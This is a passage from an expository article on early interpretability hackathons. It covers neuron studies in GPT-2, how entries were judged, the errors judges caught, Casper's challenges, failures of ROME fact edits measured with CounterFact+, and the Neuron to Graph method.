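To test this on a larger scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head was active, then use it to classify new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so a typical explanation was only slightly useful, though some heads scored much higher. Ablation gave better support. Removing a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active than on others, a statistically significant difference in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested. But the drops were small, possibly because other heads took over.

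Gurnee, Horsley, Nanda and colleagues found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that neurons which promote particular tokens are common. They studied five versions each of GPT-2 small and medium, trained from different random starting weights. They compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary, as congruence does, but used cosine similarity when counting such neurons across layers. "Prediction neurons", which raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, became increasingly common from about halfway through the model. "Suppression neurons", which lower the probability of such a set, became much more common at the very end.

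Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons often affect the same set of tokens, which changes the picture of one neuron for one token. They suggested that the model combines these neurons to get a more reliable estimate. Neuron 892 may be unusual in standing out so far from the rest, and Miller and Neo designed their second search to find such exceptions.

Second, suppression neurons were much more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. A researcher who saw only that a neuron was active just before years could easily conclude that it predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely. The patching result and the neuron's positive congruence rule out suppression for the " an" neuron, which the Neuroscope examples alone could not have done.

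Gurnee and colleagues also found that only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other versions of the same model. They did not study GPT-2 Large, so it is unclear whether a retrained copy would have its own version of neuron 892. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such shared neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them stay shared later in training. Ablating them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

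None of this explains how a model predicts that the word after the article will begin with a vowel. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies that question in the Qwen-3 family. One of its prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". Unlike "apple" in the earlier prompt, "accountant" does not appear in the text. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. This fits Miller and Neo's trouble with GPT-2 small and their guess that smaller models rely on the more common article.

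Hanna and Ameisen studied features from transcoders instead of single neurons. Transcoders are networks that imitate a model's MLPs while keeping most of their features at zero. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", before the model produced the article. Setting such features to zero made correct predictions of "an" less likely but had almost no effect on "a". When a model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely.

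These features mostly worked through other features that promote the articles themselves. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could only affect the logits directly, the effects were much weaker. Neuron 892 seems to play a similar role to the article features in GPT-2 Large, although the models are too different to match their parts one to one. Steering the Qwen models with the noun features often made them write the noun but seldom the article, so the rest of the sentence probably has to make an article likely first.

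## How entries were judged and what the judges caught

Participants first rated one another's entries, and expert judges then chose the winners. In November 2022 the judges were Nanda and Kran. The Alignment Jam (2022) page set out five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What raters had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety relevance | 2 | How well the team argues that its result helps people understand and align neural networks |
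| Interpretability | 1 | How much the field learns, for example from a new method |
| Novelty | 1 | Whether the result is new and surprising |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its idea on more than one or two prompts |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether others could easily repeat the work, and whether the rater expects the result to hold |

Each rater had to score five assigned entries before choosing any others, so that people could not rate only the projects they liked. Apart reported 1,085 ratings, but that figure counts each criterion separately. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 217 ratings of whole entries, each with five scores. About 70 people had submitted something. If only they voted, they rated about three entries each on average, and many never finished their five.

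Every entry could therefore get several readers, including one who knew the field very well. But the rules did not require anyone to rerun the code. Raters scored reproducibility by whether they expected the results to reproduce, which was a guess unless they ran the code. There was little time to do that, because a judge who read all 25 entries in the four hours of judging had less than ten minutes for each. Rees, Hughes and Reid (2022) came first for novelty with *Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper*, an entry on a speech recognition model. They had no time to put the code for one experiment in the report, so they posted a link in the comments.

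### Where participants and judges disagreed

In January 2023 the criteria were almost the same, and the judges were to pick the top four "informed by" the participants' scores, according to the Alignment Jam page. There were far fewer scores to inform them. The website that hosted the entries, itch.io, lowers the score of any entry with fewer ratings than the median. The published numbers fit the formula

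adjusted score = raw score × √(*n* / *m*),

where *n* is the entry's number of ratings and *m* is the median. An entry by four students, Ellis, Kraus and colleagues (2023), *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, had a raw score of 4.5 for novelty from two ratings and an adjusted score of 3.67. This implies a median of three ratings per entry, compared with nine in November. With three ratings, one person who gives two stars instead of five lowers the average by a whole star.

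| January entry | Ratings | Participants' rank, interpretability | Participants' rank, safety | Judges' place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun circuit | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| "an" neuron | 5 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Sorting lists | 3 | 3 | 13 | none |
| Neuron descriptions | 4 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| One-layer SoLU model | 2 | 10 | 9 | none |

The judges seem to have cared more about interpretability than about safety relevance, since participants ranked two of the judges' top three entries near the bottom for safety. Participants ranked the "an" neuron entry only 11th for generality, which is fair because its result came from one pair of prompts. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) won nothing, although participants ranked it third for interpretability.

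The gap between the participants' scores and the judges' choices was wider in November. The entry that participants ranked first for safety relevance, interpretability and generality got no prize. Using the published weights, its average score was 3.8, compared with 3.3 for the judges' first choice. The participants' scores were therefore only advisory.

Kran, one of the organisers, also competed in January, on a team with Bussmann, Litborn and Davies that compared a trained transformer with one compiled from a program. Participants ranked their entry first for safety and novelty, but it did not place. Some entries were hard to compare. Heimersheim and Ng submitted a web tool for making interpretability plots, and one judge liked it but had "no idea how to compare it to others re a prize".

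### Errors in the winning entries

Nanda's detailed published comments on the winning entries are the best available record of what goes wrong in a weekend research sprint. He was enthusiastic about most of the projects, including the ones with mistakes.

Alex Foote, a winner in November, had written a program to find out what a neuron responds to. It takes a text that strongly activates the neuron and removes words until it has the shortest version that still does so. It then swaps words for likely substitutes, to see which changes matter. Nanda pointed out that some of these changes could not matter. GPT-2 and similar models read from left to right, so a neuron's activation at position *i* depends only on the tokens up to that point:

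*a*_i = *g*(*t*_1, …, *t*_i).

Suppose a neuron is most active at "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat". Replacing "mat" with "roof" leaves the activation at "sat" unchanged, whatever the neuron does. The program would record this as evidence that the neuron accepts both words. Foote's own example seems to show the problem. Five versions of a scrap of document code, most with different endings, all gave an activation of 2.90, while four versions with changes nearer the beginning gave 0.05 or less. We would expect the identical values if the neuron had already reached its peak before the ending, but the low values are still informative.

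Miller and Neo made a different mistake in *We Discovered An Neuron*, their January entry. They multiplied the neuron's activation by −1 and called this ablation, but that reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it. If a neuron with an activation of 4 adds 2 to the logit for " an", setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 2, but changing it to −4 lowers it by 4, which makes the neuron look twice as important.

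GPT-2 also never produces an activation of −4, because its non-linear function, GELU, gives values no lower than about −0.17. The later layers therefore receive an input unlike anything in training and may fail for that reason alone. Nanda recommended replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on some other text. He found the patching results convincing and the rest of the notebook weaker. The other judge listed ablation among the steps the team had done well, so only Nanda told Miller and Neo about the error.

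In *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, Lo (2023) tried to describe neurons automatically. Lo took the 20 texts that most activated each neuron and used FastText, a tool that measures word similarity, to check whether the most active tokens were related in meaning. The program then tested whether similar words also activated the neuron, and GPT-3 wrote a description from the tokens and a few of their neighbours.

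Nanda looked up one of the neurons and found that it activated on the "1" in "Page: 1", in one particular document format. The program's description was much less specific. Comparing the tokens themselves will show that they are all numbers, but may not show that the neuron doesn't activate on numbers elsewhere. Testing "1" in other sentences would have revealed this. Nanda also worried about words that the model splits into several tokens, because a fragment such as "app" from "nappies" has no useful meaning to compare.

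Other problems were in the reporting. Ellis, Kraus and colleagues studied how a small model produces a suitable noun for a verb, such as "pool" for "swim". Nanda could not tell from their figures which prompts they had patched into which, and he found no measure of how well the model did the task. Without this information, a reader cannot interpret the patching results.

An expert can catch all of these errors by reading the report or looking up a neuron, but would find it much harder to spot a mislabelled array or a bug in the code that way.

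### The pronoun circuit

Mathwin and Corlouer (2023) won second place in January with *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*. They wanted to know how the model completes a question such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where the right next word is "he".

They used ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a program that does the patching automatically. It treats the model as a graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs at particular positions in the text and the edges are the connections between them. The procedure has four steps:

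1. Write a set of prompts, and a matching baseline set without the information that the model needs. Mathwin and Corlouer replaced the name with "That person", which does not reveal a gender.
2. Choose a measure of how well the model does the task, and a threshold τ.
3. Take one connection at a time and replace what passes along it with the value from the baseline prompt. If this changes the measure by less than τ, delete the connection.
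4. Run the circuit that is left and compare its performance with the full model's.

A high threshold gives a small circuit that may do the task badly, and a low one gives a circuit too cluttered to understand. One circuit Mathwin and Corlouer found kept 65% of the full model's performance with only 5% of the attention head-position pairs. Another did better than the full model. Similarly, neuron 892 alone did slightly better than its whole layer.

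Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the project as an example of new research with ACDC. They ran ACDC on 100 of the prompts with a threshold of 0.05. In their description, a head in the first layer processes the name, and heads in layers 4 and 6 then carry information from the name to the word "is", where the MLP in layer 7 also plays a part. Heads in layers 9 and 10 read from "is" and produce the pronoun. Mathwin's team checked that these heads attend to the expected words when the model runs normally. They may have done this after the weekend, because Nanda, commenting on the entry, asked to see the attention patterns.

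Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and the example prompt has about ten tokens, so there are about 1,440 pairs of head and position, and 5% of them is 72. But words like "really" and "great" probably have nothing to do with the pronoun, so any method would discard them. If only the name, "is" and the last token matter, there are 432 relevant pairs, and 72 is one in six. Nanda offered this as a guess and said he would love to be proved wrong.

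The criticism of the baseline is more serious. A prompt about Dave and a prompt about "That person" differ both in gender and in whether they contain a name. Patching between them picks up every component that handles either difference, including those that detect the name and retrieve it later. Nanda suspected that these made up a significant part of the circuit. He would have used a name of the opposite gender, so that both prompts contain a name and only the gender changes. The original baseline is defensible if the aim is to explain the whole task, but it is poorly suited to finding where the model stores gender.

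The judges did not catch everything. Mathwin later reported and corrected an error in the graphs of information flow, which neither judge's comment mentions.

### Problems with a known answer

Nanda thought the pronoun circuit probably contained too much, but nobody had the right circuit to compare it with. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two challenges whose solutions were easier to check. For each, Casper invented a rule for labelling data, trained a small network on the labels and kept the rule secret. Solvers had to recover the rule from the network and explain how the network worked.

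In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper mainly criticizes cherry-picking, arguing that researchers too often choose models and tasks on which their methods are likely to succeed. A hackathon team can do the same, and having only a weekend gives it every reason to, but in these challenges someone else had chosen the problem.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. The network in the first challenge sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, May 2023), they report that its 200 neurons include 48 that detect similarity to a particular image of a "1", 31 that detect similarity to its negative, and 121 that do nothing. If *x*_i are the pixels of an image and *c*_i those of the "1", the similarity is

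*s* = Σ_i *x*_i (*c*_i − 0.5).

The network puts an image in class 0 if *s* lies in a middle range and in class 1 if it is very high or very low. Casper's secret rule used the distance *d* = Σ_i |*x*_i − *c*_i|, with class 0 for medium distances. The two rules look different but nearly coincide. If every pixel of the "1" is either 0 or 1 and the other image's pixels lie between them, then

*d* = Σ_i *c*_i − 2*s*,

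so a medium distance is the same thing as a medium similarity. Real digits have some grey pixels, which makes the match approximate. The rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found agreed with the network's labels on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed their answer.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also had trouble with ablation. When they set the detectors for the negative image to zero, almost every image moved into class 1. These neurons normally rested below zero, so setting them to zero switched them on. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn instead used each neuron's lowest value in the dataset, the ablation worked as they had predicted. Miller and Neo had run the ablation test incorrectly, but this result shows that even the standard version can mislead.

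Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other images wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. They swapped all the neurons at once, and 93–94% of the labels stayed the same.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, labels pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote in their second post that it had more or less memorised the shapes the labels form when plotted on a grid. Its embeddings place each pair of numbers along two directions, and the MLP assigns class 1 if the pair passes a threshold on both. Causal scrubbing preserved 94% accuracy. They did not find Casper's rule and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, because the network had never learned it.

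Casper accepted this as solved "with an asterisk". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not see the result as a failure, since they had wanted to know what the model was doing and had mostly found out. Casper agreed that the explanation was good but drew the more pessimistic conclusion that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a neat program, researchers should expect less from attempts to reverse-engineer them. The solution also did not explain why the network made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between the two classes. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes another researcher's later attempt at the same network.

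A secret rule is therefore an imperfect check on an explanation, because it records how Casper made the labels, and a network can reproduce nearly all of them in some other way. In the second challenge, Casper still had to decide whether the explanation was good enough, much as a hackathon judge does. In the first, one person found the rule without doing any interpretability, by playing with the model and using the image of the "1" that Casper had given as a hint. Solvers also had to explain the mechanism because a correct answer alone didn't show that the methods worked.

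### How much of this happened at a hackathon

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both challenges during an Alignment Jam, probably the one in April 2023, and submitted an early version of the first solution when it ended. They estimated that it took about 24 hours per challenge to "basically get the solutions". Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on the interventions, the causal scrubbing and the write-up. The posts appeared on 9 and 25 May.

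If the 24 hours per challenge are the two researchers' combined time, each of them spent 24 hours on the two challenges in total, which is just possible in a weekend. If each researcher spent 24 hours on each challenge, they must have continued after the weekend. The main ideas seem to have come largely from the hackathon, while the tests that Casper found most compelling came later. The zero-ablation problem probably also surfaced in those extra days.

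Heimersheim and Hobbhahn were also not typical participants. They describe themselves as "two somewhat experienced researchers", and several other people who tried the challenges told Casper that they got stuck. The posts leave out most of the failed approaches. On the transformer, the pair tried attention patterns, patching and neuron ablation before they noticed the structure in the embeddings.

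Researchers have since built larger shared tests. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the creators chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that they had not, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are closer to a weekend's work. Each month the lab releases a small network trained on a simple algorithmic task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list, and solvers work out what it learned.

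## Two weekend projects that became papers

Two of the four winning entries of November 2022 became research papers within eight months. For one, a team had found a side effect of editing facts in a language model. For the other, Alex Foote had written the neuron-description program that Nanda criticised for changing words that could not matter. Each entry already contained its paper's central idea but relied on a few examples, and the researchers did most of the measuring afterwards.

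### Moving the Louvre to Rome

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact stored in a language model without retraining it. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For example, an edit can change the model's completion of "The Louvre is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Researchers usually test such methods with false facts because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so any change must come from the edit.

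The method treats part of an MLP as a memory. At each position in the text, the MLP's neurons have a list of activations *k*, the key. A weight matrix *W* turns this list into *Wk*, the value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. To edit the fact about the Louvre, a researcher takes the key *k*\* at the last token of "Louvre" and searches for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Rome". They then replace *W* with

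*Ŵ* = *W* + *a b*ᵀ,

where *a* is a column of numbers and *b*ᵀ a row. They choose the two so that *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*, while *Ŵk* stays as close as possible to *Wk* for other keys. A matrix that is the product of one column and one row has rank one, hence the name.

A good edit should be specific, meaning that it leaves other facts unchanged. In the example on the ROME project page, a model that learns the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not conclude that every other tourist attraction is there too.

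Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson and Jochem Hölscher spent the November hackathon looking for model edits that went wrong. They found that changing a fact with ROME did not update the facts that follow from it. After the edit "The Louvre is in Rome", the model's outputs did not place the Louvre in Italy, and after "Michelle Obama is married to Trump", they did not name Michelle Obama as Trump's spouse.

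They also found what they called "loud facts". After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, any mention of the Louvre could make it answer "Rome" to an unrelated question. For example, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Training the model a little further on the new fact (fine-tuning) seemed to cause this problem less often.

The weekend report did not establish how common this was. The team proposed a stricter measure, Specificity+, and predicted that it would expose loud facts in ROME and possibly in other editing methods. Nanda encouraged them to write the work up publicly.

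### From one example to a benchmark

The standard test at the time was CounterFact, a dataset released with the ROME method. It contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, each with prompts about "neighbours", other subjects that share the original answer. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After that edit, the model should still answer "French" to a neighbourhood prompt about Montesquieu's native language.

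These prompts do not mention Darrieux, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault that appears when the subject of the edit is in the text.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues fixed this by putting the edited statement before each prompt. For example, the model has to continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They named the new version CounterFact+.

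They kept CounterFact's main measure, the Neighborhood Score. This is the proportion of prompts on which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the answer from the edit. In the example, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English".

The score ignores all other words. This matters because the Louvre edit also raised the logit for "Vatican", which is related to Rome but is neither the old answer nor the new one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions:

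NKL = Σ_w *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*)).

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives to *w* as the next token, *P*\*(*w*) is the edited model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if the edit changed nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives "French" 80% and "English" 20%, and the edited model gives them 40% and 60%. Then, using natural logarithms,

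NKL = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33.

### How much of the damage came from the edit

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and FT-L. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the edit over several MLPs. FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to one layer, with a limit on how much any weight can change. The table gives the Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. The last column is each method's drop in score minus the unedited model's drop.

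| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+. The new prompts contain the wrong answer, and language models tend to favour words that have just appeared. This could account for 0.20 of ROME's fall of 0.46. The remaining 0.26, or 57%, is the better estimate of the edit's effect.

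Subtraction assumes that the two effects add up. If the longer prompt instead lowers every model's score by the same proportion, it would have reduced ROME's score from 0.79 to 0.60, and the edit would be responsible for the remaining 0.27 of the drop. The results are similar under either assumption. Sampling error is also small, since the 99% confidence intervals for these scores are only about 0.01 wide.

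ROME scored 4 percentage points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+, so the hidden damage is large. Comparing only ROME's own two scores would overstate that damage by more than three-quarters, because the unedited model also scored lower on CounterFact+.

Smaller models showed the same pattern. On GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME's score fell from 0.76 to 0.14 and the unedited model's fell from 0.78 to 0.52, so the edit accounts for 0.36 of ROME's 0.62 drop. For both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, MEMIT had the best Neighborhood Score on CounterFact, but FT-L had the best on CounterFact+. FT-L's edits are less likely to hold when someone rewords the question, so this result does not make it the better editing method.

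The KL measure mostly showed a similar pattern. On GPT-J, it rose about fivefold for ROME and almost elevenfold for MEMIT between the two benchmarks, but only by 60% for FT-L.

However, the published KL values are too small to fit the formula. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence this small could change the difference in probability between two tokens by only about 0.006 on average. But in the same paper, the average difference between the correct and the edited answer falls by 0.23, from 0.11 in the unedited model to −0.12 after ROME. The code probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary instead of summing, in which case the true figure would be about 0.9. This error would shrink all the values for a model by the same factor, so the comparison between methods would still hold.

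The team posted the paper in May 2023, six months after the hackathon. It appeared in July in the Findings of the ACL, a publication of the main conference on computational linguistics. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues credit the hackathon with the first versions of the experiments. Hölscher, the third member of the weekend team, appears in the acknowledgements, and Esben Kran, Ioannis Konstas and Fazl Barez joined as co-authors. The paper does not include the experiments on marriage and on the Louvre's country.

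### What later researchers made of loud facts

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 1,683 facts, some from CounterFact, in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. When the edited statement came before the prompt, unedited GPT-J scored 62% and GPT-J edited with ROME scored 30%, close to the 63% and 33% from two years earlier.

They also used prompts that mention the subject without stating the edit. After editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, for instance, they asked for its colour. These prompts give the model no false statement to copy, so they should not lower the score by themselves, but ROME still reduced it from 80% to 12%. The prompts are closer to the weekend team's "Louvre is cool" than CounterFact+ is, and the result rules out copying as the whole explanation.

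Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads. ROME stores the new answer at the position of the edited subject. When the subject appears in the text, some heads at the last position attend to it too strongly and retrieve the new answer, even if the question is about something else. They checked this by copying attention weights from the original model into the edited one, a form of activation patching. This made the correct answers more likely and the edited answers less likely.

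They then changed the editing procedure to penalize attention heads that attend too much to the subject. This raised ROME's score from 30% to 49% on the prompts with the edited statement, recovering about 60% of the loss. On the questions about other properties of the subject, the score rose from 12% to 28%, still far below the original 80%. Almost all edits still succeeded, and success on reworded questions fell only slightly, from just under 100% to 96%.

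Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had tested only one edit at a time and listed this as a limitation. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) examined many edits to the same model. With both ROME and MEMIT, new edits kept affecting other stored facts and eventually caused a catastrophic loss of earlier knowledge.

The team left out of its paper the finding that the model does not update related facts after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Kholmovaia, 2026) reports that edits suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it, which would explain this finding. Interfering with the suppression during editing lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%.

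CounterFact+ has not replaced CounterFact. In July 2026, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori still used data derived from CounterFact to evaluate ROME and MEMIT in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They found that edits left the models stable in most cases, with rare collapses under ROME. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) was less favourable and supported the weekend team's warning, concluding that current evaluations substantially overestimate how reliable even single edits are.

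### From shortened texts to Neuron to Graph

Foote's program shortens texts and swaps words. At the hackathon, he tried it on two neurons and found patterns that were not obvious from the original texts. A person still had to decide from the results what each neuron did, and the entry included no test of whether that decision was right.

*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the first version of Neuron to Graph, turned the output into a prediction that a computer could check. The team presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, about five months after the hackathon. Nanda, who had judged the project, co-wrote the paper.

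The method has four steps. Suppose that, in the earlier sentence "the cat sat on the mat", a neuron is most active at "sat", with an activation of 4.

1. **Pruning.** The program finds the key token, where the neuron is most active, and removes the text before it. It then puts the preceding tokens back one by one until the activation is at least half the original. If "sat" alone gives 0.5 and "cat sat" gives 2.4, the program stops at "cat sat".
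2. **Importance.** It hides each token in turn behind a padding token and measures the effect on the key token: *I* = 1 − *a*_masked / *a*. If hiding "cat" lowers the activation from 2.4 to 0.3, the importance of "cat" is 1 − 0.3/2.4 = 0.875.
3. **Substitution.** BERT, a language model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, suggests replacements for the important tokens, such as "dog" for "cat". The program runs the new texts through the original model to see whether the neuron still responds.
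4. **Graph.** The program combines the texts into a branching structure. Each path starts at a token that activates the neuron and runs backwards through the context. Tokens with an importance above 0.75 keep their place, and the others become wildcards that match anything.

One real graph describes a neuron that activates on "except" after any of several other tokens. To use a graph on new text, the program starts at each token and works backwards. If the context matches a complete path, the program predicts the activation stored at the end of that path.

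Foote and colleagues also dealt with Nanda's objection to changing words after the key token. They now remove the sentences after the one containing it. Any later words left in the key token's own sentence would do no harm. If "on the mat" remains after "sat", hiding "mat" leaves the activation at "sat" at 2.4, so the importance of "mat" is 1 − 2.4/2.4 = 0, and the program never uses BERT to replace it. In the longer version of the paper, they cut the text off at the key token.

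### Testing the graphs

Foote and colleagues used a six-layer transformer with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They picked 50 neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts from Neuroscope that activated it most, built a graph from ten of them, and tested the graph on the other ten.

They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the proportion of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the proportion of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two:

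F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They calculated the scores separately for tokens on which the neuron fired. Most neurons don't fire on most tokens, so a useless graph that never predicted firing would still be right nearly all the time.

The average F1 fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the sixth and last. Recall fell from 0.85 to 0.67 and precision from 0.74 to 0.45, so on average more than half of the predicted firings in the last layer were false. Early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in short contexts. Later ones respond to broader ideas, such as software licensing, which people can express in many ways. The graph matches only the exact tokens it has stored.

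The test also covered only the texts that activate each neuron most. A neuron may respond to something else at lower activations, and neither the graph nor the test would show it.

In May 2023, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to all 18,432 neurons in the model. This took about 48 hours on a single modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. The team, which now included Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh, also compared the graphs with two much simpler methods. One stores every token and the highest activation seen on it, and the other stores each token together with the five before it.

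| Layer | N2G, 50 neurons | N2G, all neurons | Single tokens | Token with five before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Sixth | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G had the best F1 in every layer, but much of its advantage came from balancing false positives against missed firings. In the first layer, the lookup with five preceding tokens had a precision of 0.97, compared with N2G's 0.67, but it found only 13% of the firings. A lookup of the activating tokens alone already had an F1 of 0.53, so adding context helped but did not describe the neuron completely.

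The full set of graphs also allowed searches that nobody could do by reading texts one neuron at a time. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same tokens appeared both as context and as triggers, and found a neuron that seemed to respond to repeated sequences of almost any tokens. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs, including one pair split between the second and fifth layers.

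### Where N2G is useful now

Shortly before the longer paper came out, other researchers used GPT-4 to write plain-English explanations of neurons. Foote and colleagues acknowledged this approach but argued that graphs are easier to search and compare. But a written explanation can name an abstract idea, which a collection of exact tokens cannot.

Written explanations have since become a common way of describing features from sparse autoencoders, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as part of how such autoencoders explain a model's activations. N2G is still used mainly because it is cheap. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's researchers wanted to check whether explanations of features were too broad. Doing this with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used an improved version of N2G, which they described as substantially less expressive but "much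 cheaper".

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied N2G to the features of an autoencoder that represents a whole step in a chain of reasoning instead of a single token. N2G's patterns predicted when these features were active, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.79 on two sets of maths problems and 0.76 on code. The scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.64 with an autoencoder that allowed fewer active features. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro summarise the patterns in a few words, so N2G can be combined with written explanations.

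### What the weekend entries lacked

Each paper began with one narrow observation. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues focused on what happens when a prompt mentions the edited subject, and dropped the other half of their weekend report. Foote already had the pruning and the substitutions, and mostly needed a way to check whether the resulting description was correct.

A team could add a sentence to the start of a prompt with one line of code on a Sunday morning. The paper also needed thousands of edits, three models, and comparisons with two other editing methods and the unedited model. The comparison with the unedited model considerably changed the size of the effect. Testing N2G on texts it had not used showed that it worked much less well in later layers, which two well-chosen neurons could not have shown.

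Both teams also had experienced help. Kran, Konstas and Barez joined both projects. Konstas was an academic at Heriot-Watt University, and Foresight Institute's *Interpretability for Safety and Alignment* lists an Amazon internship on interpretability among Barez's earlier jobs, along with a role in running Apart. Cohen and Nanda commented on the ROME work, and Cohen also co-wrote the longer N2G paper. The author lists do not show exactly who did what, but both papers mark Barez as an equal contributor alongside members of the original teams.

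Both projects show that a good weekend result can become a useful paper when people who know how to publish research spend months working on it with the team. It is much less clear whether Foote or the ROME team would have produced a useful paper alone. The same small group helped with both projects, so they are not two independent tests of what a hackathon team can do.

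## What was submitted and how much of it was published

Few of the entries to the first two interpretability hackathons were developed as far as the ROME and N2G projects. For November 2022, Apart Research counted 25 entries but lists only 24 titles. For January 2023, 14 of the 15 entries have a title or a short description. The table sorts the entries by each team's main aim.

| Kind of entry | November 2022 | January 2023 | Example |
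|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | 6 | 3 | Foote's program for shortening texts |
| Studies of one behaviour | 5 | 4 | The "an" neuron |
| Toy or small models | 4 | 3 | A transformer that finds the minimum of a list |
| Tests of published claims | 4 | 0 | Side effects of ROME |
| Visualisations and web apps | 2 | 2 | Interactive Layerscope |
| Conceptual pieces | 0 | 1 | Repeated summarisation |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 | "Regularly Oversimplifying Neural Networks" |
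| No title or description | 1 | 1 | |

The counts are approximate. Some entries fit two rows, such as the study of how a one-layer model picks a noun to go with a verb, and a few November entries were categorized by guessing from their titles.

### New methods and single behaviours

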